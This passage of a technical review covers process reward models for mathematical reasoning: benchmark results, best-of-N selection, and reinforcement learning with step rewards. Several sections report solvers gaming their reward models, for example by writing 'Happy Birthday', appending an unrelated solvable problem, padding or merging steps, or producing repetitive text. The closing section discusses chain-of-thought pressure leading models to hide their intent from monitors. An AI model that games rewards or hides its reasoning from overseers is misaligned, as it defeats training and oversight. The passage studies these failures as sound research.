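Many of the PRMs classify too many wrong steps as correct. ReasonEval-7B classified 95.5% of the right steps correctly but only 21.2% of the wrong ones, while the figures for GPT-4o were 82.9% and 58.2%. Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B were also better at detecting errors late in a solution, whereas position made little difference for the proprietary critics.

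### Hard2Verify

One reason Pandit and colleagues give for building Hard2Verify in October 2025 is that errors GPT-4o inserts on request may not resemble the errors solvers make on their own. Another is that most ProcessBench problems have a short final answer, and its solutions come from fairly weak models. Hard2Verify contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 competition problems, and 78.5% of the solutions are to open-ended problems.

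Under the strict grading, a step is wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake, even if it follows logically from that mistake, or if it makes a true claim without enough support. Experts marked 780 of the 1,860 steps as incorrect. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout.

The next table gives F1 for finding the first error, with ProcessBench scores where they are available.

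| Model | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (critic) | | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B (critic) | | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (critic) | | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Universal-PRM | 74.3 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (critic) | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (critic) | 58.0 | 2.5 |

The PRMs' scores fell by more than half from their ProcessBench levels, and the older critics' scores fell even more. The highest-scoring models all reason at length before giving a verdict. The weaker prompted critics failed because they approved nearly every step. Pandit and colleagues observe that the ranking roughly follows the models' ability to solve hard problems, and suggest that a verifier may need some of that ability.

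The drop can't be attributed to harder problems alone, because the solvers and the grading standard also changed. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality holds at a single point, then used it as if it held everywhere. Seed-OSS-36B, an open critic, marked the step as correct. A PRM trained mainly on calculation errors may have had few examples of this kind of gap.

A score of 37.3 is poor but well above chance for finding the first error among nine steps. Pandit and colleagues describe the PRMs as worse than random guessing because they assume a guesser would score 50. That baseline is right for a yes-or-no verdict on one step, but finding the first error among nine by guessing is much harder.

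How critics are asked to review a solution also matters. When they had to label every step, and a program then took the first step labelled wrong, GPT-5's score rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Longer reasoning also helped, raising gpt-oss-20B's F1 on individual steps from 59.7 at its lowest reasoning setting to 70.9 at its highest. A majority vote over up to 16 quick reviews was hardly better than a single review. Rahman and colleagues got a clear gain from 16 votes when they labelled training data, but on easier problems. The results probably differ because most quick reviews of an Olympiad proof miss the same flaw, so a majority vote doesn't catch it.

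The three solvers also checked their own solutions, and they usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a sign that a verifier need not be as strong as the solver. The result is encouraging, but the comparison sets a low bar, because a verifier that approved every step would agree with the experts exactly as often as the solver had been right.

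### Scores from 2026

The newest PRM results on ProcessBench, from papers about training methods, don't beat the Qwen team's scores from January 2025. Among the 2026 methods described earlier, state propagation reached an average F1 of 65.8, and the repeated relabelling of Xie and colleagues reached 57.4. These experiments were designed to measure what a method adds under fixed conditions, not to reach the highest possible score. ProcessBench also probably leaves little room to separate today's strongest models, since o1-mini scored 87.9 on it in 2024.

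Chi and Wang included some newer general models in tests published in May 2026. On their logic puzzles, Gemini 3.1 identified the first error in 82.5% of the solutions, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 33.3% and Kimi K2.5 in 10.3%. Yet Kimi K2.5 classified 63.2% of the individual steps correctly, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3.2's 60.8%, so accuracy on steps is a poor guide to how well a model locates the first error.

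Chi and Wang conclude that locating the first error is more than ordinary step classification, but part of the gap in accuracy arises because a judge must classify several steps correctly in a row. To locate a first error at step 4, it has to be right four times. GPT-5 was right on 86.6% of steps, so it would do this 56% of the time if its mistakes were independent, which is close to its actual 57.5%.

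In May 2026, Gadetsky and colleagues reported that their PRM, trained without any labels, beat majority voting by up to 6.9 percentage points when choosing among 256 solutions from a 1-billion-parameter solver. In best-of-8 tests, it was competitive with PRMs trained on human step labels.

### Does finding errors help with choosing solutions?

The best evidence that it does comes from the Qwen team's own 7-billion-parameter PRM. It has the same base model as the PRM trained on PRM800K, but a higher F1 (73.5 versus 56.5) and higher best-of-8 accuracy (67.6% versus 64.9%). It also beat majority voting on all seven test sets.

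Across the eleven PRMs that Zhang and colleagues ran through both tests, the correlation between F1 and best-of-8 accuracy is 0.84. The Qwen team's two PRMs lead on both measures, and without them the correlation falls to 0.33, which could easily be chance with only nine models. A PRM's ability to find errors may help it choose among answers only once that ability is very good, or the Qwen PRMs may have had better training data for both tasks.

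A reward model can be good at choosing answers without being good at finding errors. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an ORM, has about half the F1 score of the same-size PRM at finding errors, but its best-of-8 accuracy was 68.9%, against the PRM's 69.3%. When both chose among 64 samples on a slightly different set of tests, the ORM scored higher, with 60.5% against 59.2%.

Song and colleagues found no relationship between a PRM's PRMBench score and how well it chose solutions. They had seven PRMs choose among eight solutions to problems from MATH and OlympiadBench. The two tests put the two PRMs in the same order in only about half of the 21 pairs. For example, Math-Shepherd beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B at choosing solutions, 74.3% to 73.4%, although it was 18.5 points behind on PRMBench.

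This isn't strong evidence that the abilities are unrelated. Each of the seven PRMs chose a right answer between 72.7% and 75.1% of the time, a range so narrow that chance could change their order. Majority voting scored a surprisingly low 56.1% on the same problems. Perhaps many of the samples were unfinished, in which case a PRM could have beaten the vote just by preferring complete solutions.

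Part of the answer may be how a program uses the verdicts. Zhang and colleagues tried QwQ-32B-Preview as a critic in two ways. In the first, it marked each step of each solution, and the program kept the solution with the largest share of steps marked correct. Accuracy was 65.3%, below majority voting. In the second, it compared solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament, and accuracy was 67.6%. Since both used the same critic, its ability to find errors can't explain the difference.

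In another experiment, a solver proposed eight candidates for each step, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which is good at finding errors, kept the one it scored highest. This gave 66.6% accuracy, practically the same as the 66.5% from letting the ORM choose among eight complete solutions. Zhang and colleagues point out that such a search can't go back after a mistake, and that a correct step doesn't necessarily lead towards the answer.

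### Harder problems and other subjects

PRMs trained on human labels transfer to harder problems better than those trained on rollout labels. PRM800K contains only MATH problems, but the F1 of the PRM trained on it fell only modestly, from 62.6 on MATH to 44.3 on the harder Omni-MATH. The F1 of the PRM trained on 860,000 solutions with rollout labels fell from 47.3 to 19.8, probably because rollout labels are least reliable on hard problems.

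A PRM may also have trouble judging solutions from a solver stronger than itself. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beat majority voting by 1.4 points when a solver of its own size wrote the solutions. When a 72-billion-parameter solver wrote them, the 7B PRM scored 69.9%, slightly below majority voting at 70.2%, while the larger PRM scored 70.7%.

Beyond mathematics, the results depend even more on the solver. MMLU STEM is a set of multiple-choice questions on science and technical subjects, as well as mathematics. These are the best-of-8 results of Zhang and colleagues:

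| Way of choosing | Solutions by the 7B solver | Solutions by the 72B solver |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 73.8% | 84.9% |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 70.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 74.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 81.1% | 82.3% |

The larger PRM helped the weaker solver a great deal, but with the stronger solver, every reward model in the test did worse than majority voting. Lightman and colleagues got a better result on science exams. Their PRM beat majority voting by 8.3 points in chemistry and 4.5 in physics, but it was much larger and chose among 100 samples.

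PRMs can also transfer between mathematics and logic. Chi and Wang used two scorers adapted to mathematics to choose among eight solutions to logic problems. Average accuracy was 61.0% and 60.1%, compared with 56.7% when the base model chose and 61.5% for their own PRM, trained on logic puzzles. Results varied widely between tasks. On an object-tracking task, the better mathematical scorer reached 66.7%, compared with 56.2% for the logic PRM. On FOLIO, a set of formal logic problems, it scored 51.2%, below both the logic PRM (58.4%) and the base model (54.3%).

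Transfer from logic to mathematics looked much weaker than transfer from mathematics to logic, since training on logic puzzles raised average F1 on ProcessBench only to 19.2. But ProcessBench measures how well a model finds errors in mathematics, while the test on logic problems measured only how often the chosen answer was right. A scorer trained on mathematics could have done well on the logic problems without being able to identify the wrong step.

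## Rewarding steps while training the solver

When a program uses a process reward model (PRM) to choose among samples, the solver stays the same, and the PRM only has to rank what the solver writes. Reinforcement learning changes the solver to raise its scores, which pushes it toward whatever the PRM overrates. Suppose the PRM greatly overrates one kind of bad solution, which the solver writes once in 10,000 attempts. When choosing the best of 64 samples, the PRM would score such a solution on about 0.6% of problems. A training run that samples 256,000 solutions would produce it about 26 times even if it stayed equally rare, but each high score makes it more probable.

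The PRM also becomes less reliable as training goes on. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the solver's output moves further from the text the reward model learned from, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

### Why adding up step scores pays for empty steps

Reinforcement learning normally maximises a sum of rewards, and Pan and colleagues write the objective for step rewards as the expected sum of all the step scores. If the scores are positive, every extra step raises the total, even if it contributes nothing. The next table uses the earlier PRM scores for solutions A and B of the pen problem, with extra steps that are true but don't help solve it, such as "36 is a perfect square", scored at 0.99 each. Total progress is the final value minus the solver's initial chance of success, which is again 80%.

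| Solution | Steps | Sum of scores | Minimum score | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 3 | 2.90 | 0.95 | +0.20 |
| A with five empty steps | 8 | 7.85 | 0.95 | +0.20 |
| B (wrong) | 3 | 1.68 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| B with two empty steps | 5 | 3.66 | 0.10 | −0.80 |

When the step scores are summed, two empty steps are enough to put the wrong solution ahead of the right one. Averaging doesn't fix this, because the same two steps raise B's average from 0.56 to 0.73.

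Rewarding a solution by its lowest step score removes the gain from adding steps, since an extra step can never raise the minimum. Rewarding progress, the change in value at each step, also removes it, because an empty step leaves the value unchanged. But the minimum favours short solutions, including ones that don't solve anything, because they have fewer chances of a low score. Total progress is safe if the last value comes from checking the final answer, but if a model estimates that value, the solver can raise its total by ending with text that the model overrates.

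### PURE: training on the worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested a solution's lowest step score as a training reward. Their method, PURE, gives that score as credit to every step up to and including the worst one, and gives later steps no credit. The idea is that the earlier steps led to the worst one, and the later steps couldn't change the lowest score.

They illustrate the difference with a nine-step solution from a training run. The first three steps only plan the work, and the other six carry it out. Their PRM gives wrong steps negative scores. Under the sum, a step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The last column applies the definition of the minimum exactly.

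| Step | Part of the solution | PRM score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 | planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 | planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
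| 9 | solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Summing the step rewards makes all the planning steps more probable and all the solving steps less probable, including the two that were right, so the solver learns to plan without ever solving anything. Using the minimum reward makes every step up to the worst one less probable, much as a penalty for a wrong final answer would.

In practice, PURE uses a smooth version of the minimum, which needs only a change to the scores. It replaces the score *r*ᵢ of step *i* with

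*r*ᵢ × exp(−*r*ᵢ/*T*) / (sum over all steps *j* of exp(−*r*ⱼ/*T*))

and then adds up the new scores as usual. A small *T* puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. With *T* = 0.1, the value in the experiments, the credit in the example would be about −0.66 for the first five steps, −0.58 for the next two and almost zero for the last two.

Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train three solvers from the Qwen2.5 family. The solvers trained on about 8,000 of the harder problems in MATH. Each training step used 64 problems with eight solutions each, so a run of 500 steps sampled 256,000 solutions. The table gives average accuracy on five test sets: MATH-500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. For the runs in the last column, the PRM scored every solution, and a program also checked the final answers to a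 tenth of the problems.

| Base model | Before training | Final answers only | PRM only | PRM and 10% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

The PRM columns use the minimum. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy was around 30%, well below where it had started. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. It also reached the same MATH-500 accuracy as training on final answers in about 30% as many training steps, although each step takes more computation because the PRM has to score the solutions.

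The best result, 53.3%, depends heavily on one small test. On the 40 questions of AMC 2023, the model trained with the combined reward scored 82.5%, and the one trained on final answers alone scored 60.0%. This difference accounts for 4.5 of the 5.0 points between their averages. The combined reward's gains on the other two base models are smaller but depend less on a single test, so combining the rewards probably helps.

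All these figures come from the best checkpoint saved during training, which favours a method that later breaks down. With the PRM alone, the solver began to exploit the minimum at step 270, writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM reads from left to right, so its high scores for these harmless openings did not reflect the lack of a solution after them. Checking the answers to 10% of the problems prevented this. The minimum had delayed exploitation by about 245 training steps, but Cheng and colleagues conclude that exploitation is inevitable when a PRM of this kind is the only source of reward.

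Another failure came from the baseline, the typical reward that training subtracts so that only better-than-usual solutions become more probable. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting the average reward per step from each step. If two solutions each have a total reward of 0.5 and the baseline is 0.1 per step, a ten-step solution ends up with −0.5 and a one-step solution with 0.4. The solver therefore learned to write its whole solution as one step, which left the PRM with no separate steps to judge. Subtracting the baseline per token avoided the problem.

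### The case for checking only final answers

DeepSeek had already given up on step rewards a few months before PURE. Its January 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1 lists PRMs as an unsuccessful attempt, and gives four reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, since human labelling doesn't scale and automatic labelling may not be good enough.
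- A solver will exploit a learned PRM.
- Retraining the PRM takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

PURE's results support the third reason, since changing how scores were combined delayed exploitation but didn't stop it. The first two reasons are more serious for reasoning in general than for school mathematics, where a line of working is often a natural step and a calculation is either right or wrong. They also partly reflect the limits of PRMs at the time, and several later PRMs find errors much better.

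The alternative is to let a program check the final answer and reward nothing else, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-R1 used a method known as GRPO, which compares solutions to the same problem. The weight of a solution in training is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

If two of eight solutions reach the right answer, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training applies the same weight to every step of a solution. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) cite DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 as evidence of how far models can get in mathematics and code when a program can check their work. They describe learned scores as proxies for what the developer wants.

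This success is the strongest argument against step rewards, because it required no step labels or PRM. But the formula also shows two limits of a final-answer reward. If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average and the solver learns nothing, even from good partial work. If solution C has the right final answer, its false subtraction gets the same positive weight as a correct step would. Step rewards could help in both cases if the PRM's scores are accurate.

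A solver can also exploit a check on the final answer. In one PURE run that doubled the PRM's rewards and used answer checks, long and highly repetitive solutions began to reach right answers at step 361 and were rewarded for them. By step 365, training had collapsed. Cheng and colleagues tried giving such solutions no reward, but the solver produced kinds of repetition that their detector missed. The PRM didn't stop the repetition because its training data contained no examples of endless repetition.

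After DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek returned to learned graders for proofs with the DeepSeekMath-V2 verifier described earlier. Grading whole proofs avoids having to define a step, but the verifier still has to improve as the solver improves. OpenAI has disclosed that it aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, for a reason unrelated to mathematical performance, which the last part of this section discusses.

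### PRIME: keeping the PRM up to date

PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids the cost of new step labels when retraining the PRM. Its implicit PRM learns from final-answer labels instead. A program already produces these labels during reinforcement learning by checking every new solution, so PRIME updates the PRM on the solver's latest solutions as training proceeds.

If the solver learns to use a phrase that earns a high reward but leads to wrong answers, those wrong answers become training data for the PRM, and the reward for the phrase should fall. The updates also keep the PRM trained on the solver's current style. They can't correct the reward for a phrase that appears in solutions with right answers and bad reasoning, because those solutions are labeled correct. PRIME also doesn't reduce the number of answer labels needed, and as Cheng and colleagues point out,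 it still relies heavily on checking answers. It takes more computation too, because training has to update and run another language model alongside the solver.

PRIME's published model, Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the five test sets in the PURE experiments, it averaged 48.9% accuracy, and the solver that Cheng and colleagues trained on final answers alone averaged 48.3%. In a separate comparison on six test sets, Rahman and colleagues list PRIME at 43.6% and their own solver trained on final answers at 43.9%. PRIME seems competitive with final-answer rewards, but these comparisons don't isolate the effect of its step rewards. All of the solvers started from the same base model, but they differ in training data and in preparation before reinforcement learning.

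### ScalePRM: a reward without answer keys

Rahman and colleagues used their ScalePRM models, trained on labels from repeated machine checks, to train a solver, again Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without showing it or the PRM any correct answers. They first fine-tuned the solver on 113,000 problems with solutions by a 72-billion-parameter model, so that it would write clearly marked steps. They then used NVIDIA H200 processors to train it by reinforcement learning on 17,000 other problems, with 16 solutions to each problem and a limit of 2,048 tokens per solution.

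The six test sets were the five from the PURE experiments plus AIME 2025. The first column of results in the table gives the published averages, for which the solver wrote one solution per problem and always chose the most probable token. The second column is calculated from the published results for each test set. It averages over 16 randomly sampled solutions per problem, so it is less sensitive to luck.

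| Reward | One solution | Average of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.5% | 34.6% |
| Correct final answer | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Verdict of the PRM without explanations | 44.1% | 40.3% |
| Verdict of the PRM with explanations | 47.4% | 45.2% |

The PRM that explains its judgments beat the final-answer reward by 3.5 points on the first measure and 3.7 on the second, so its advantage isn't due to chance in single samples, although the two AIME sets have only 30 questions each. Rahman and colleagues also tested rewards assigned by coip flip, and accuracy didn't improve. This check matters because some earlier gains from reinforcement learning on Qwen models turned out not to depend on meaningful rewards.

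However, the reward in the run that produced the 47.4% was only the PRM's verdict on the whole solution. The PRM writes this verdict after judging every step, so the step judgments can influence it, but every step of a solution gets the same credit, as with a final-answer reward.

The written explanations seem to matter more than the step judgments. Rahman and colleagues compared three reward models trained on the same labels. The solver's average accuracy on MATH-500 and the two AIME sets was 33.5% with a model that gave only a verdict, 34.0% with one that also judged each step, and 41.1% with one that explained each judgment. In their ProcessBench results, however, the PRM without explanations was slightly better at finding errors.

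The comparison with final answers is also uneven. The PRM has 14 billion parameters, twice as many as the solver, and learned from a 32-billion-parameter model's checks. Some of the improvement may come from the larger models' knowledge of mathematics. The PRM must also write a long explanation for every solution, while checking an answer takes almost no computation. ScalePRM is most useful where there is no answer key, and its results show that a good PRM can replace an answer key for problems like these.

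### How the solver exploited ScalePRM

The solver found three ways to exploit the PRMs, and Rahman and colleagues had to change the rewards in response.

In the first, the solver attempted the problem and then added an unrelated problem that it could solve. The PRM judged the added problem and gave a perfect score. With either kind of PRM, the training reward rose to its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero. The verdict-only model lasted about 400 steps before it collapsed in the same way. The fix was to reward a solution only if it contains exactly one marked answer and no text after it.

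The second appeared when they rewarded correct steps directly. If the PRM approves *k* of *n* steps, and *y* is its final verdict (1 or 0), the reward was

0.4 × *k*/*n* + 0.6 × *y*

A rejected solution with four correct steps out of five gets 0.32. If the solver adds 15 trivial correct steps, 19 out of 20 are correct and the reward rises to 0.38. GRPO compares solutions within a group, so even this small difference is enough to decide which ones training reinforces. In one example, the solver's solution to a problem grew from 19 steps at training step 80 to 39 steps at training step 270, as the solver split basic additions into several calculations.

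The third went in the opposite direction, toward fewer steps. Following a method from earlier work, they gave each step a reward of +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps. A correct step in a ten-step solution was worth 0.1, while a one-step solution could earn 1.0. The solver learned to put its whole solution inside one step, which the PRM usually approved. Both this and the growth in steps happened when the reward had no penalty to control the number of steps.

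One form of step reward did improve on the final verdict. Rahman and colleagues call it selective advantage. A step in a good solution gets credit only if the PRM marks it correct, and a step in a bad solution gets blame only if the PRM marks it wrong. The correct first line of solution B would no longer be penalized for the later mistake, and the false subtraction in C would get no credit. Average accuracy on MATH-500 and the two AIME sets was 44.0%, compared with 41.1% when the verdict applied to every step. This is the best evidence from ScalePRM for rewarding steps individually. But the rule also encourages padding, because a trivial correct step can get credit but never blame. Without a penalty on the number of steps, the solver's solutions kept getting longer.

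Rahman and colleagues also tried training without a reward model, rewarding each solution that agreed with the majority of 16 samples. This matched the final-answer reward at first but collapsed after 150 training steps, when the solver had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Voting worked well for making a fixed set of training labels because the models that voted were not rewarded for agreeing.

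### Should training reward the chain of thought?

Step rewards also affect how well people can oversee a model. Lightman and colleagues argue that step supervision is safer than outcome supervision because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. They also argue that the safer method does not reduce performance, since their PRM chose correct answers more often than their outcome reward model. Developers might not adopt a safer method that made their models worse.

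The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from choosing among finished samples. Lightman and colleagues didn't use their PRM to train a solver, so their results don't show whether it would still favour reasoning that people endorse once a solver was trained to raise its scores. In Uesato and colleagues' training runs, human step labels did not lower the trace error rate below that of an outcome reward model. PURE and ScalePRM show that rewarding steps can produce text that no person would endorse, such as a plan with no solution or an addition spread over several lines.

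However, rewarding the chain of thought may make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer. A solver can raise its step score by reasoning better, or by writing steps that the scorer rates highly while its answer depends on something else, and the score doesn't show which happened. Rewarding only the final answer puts no direct pressure on the wording of the steps, so people who read them to see what the model is doing have more reason to trust them.

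OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives some evidence for this concern. Training a chain of thought to meet particular criteria sometimes improved results in the short run, but it didn't remove all the unwanted behaviour and could lead a model to hide its intent. OpenAI therefore recommended against strongly optimising chains of thought. Its experiment penalised models for what they wrote about their intentions, so the result may not apply to rewarding correct arithmetic.

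Developers can apply such pressure by accident. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company exposed chains of thought to automated graders while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI found no clear sign that the chains had become harder to monitor, but it couldn't rule out effects that are more difficult to measure, and it still expects that enough pressure would make chains harder to monitor. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, mostly agrees with the analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Anthropic has had similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function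 during the training of Claude Mythos, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for training its most advanced models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. One guideline, according to The Indian Express in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning. This is a recommendation for future training, and the earlier accidents show that OpenAI hasn't always managed to follow it.

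The guideline would rule out a PRM that scores the chain of thought during training, however accurate its scores were. It would still allow a grader to check a worked solution or proof that the model presents as its answer, if the model reasons separately beforehand. That would preserve part of what Lightman and colleagues want, because the model would have to justify its answer in steps that people can endorse. But the model would get no direct feedback on the reasoning that led to the solution, including any promising partial work it left out.
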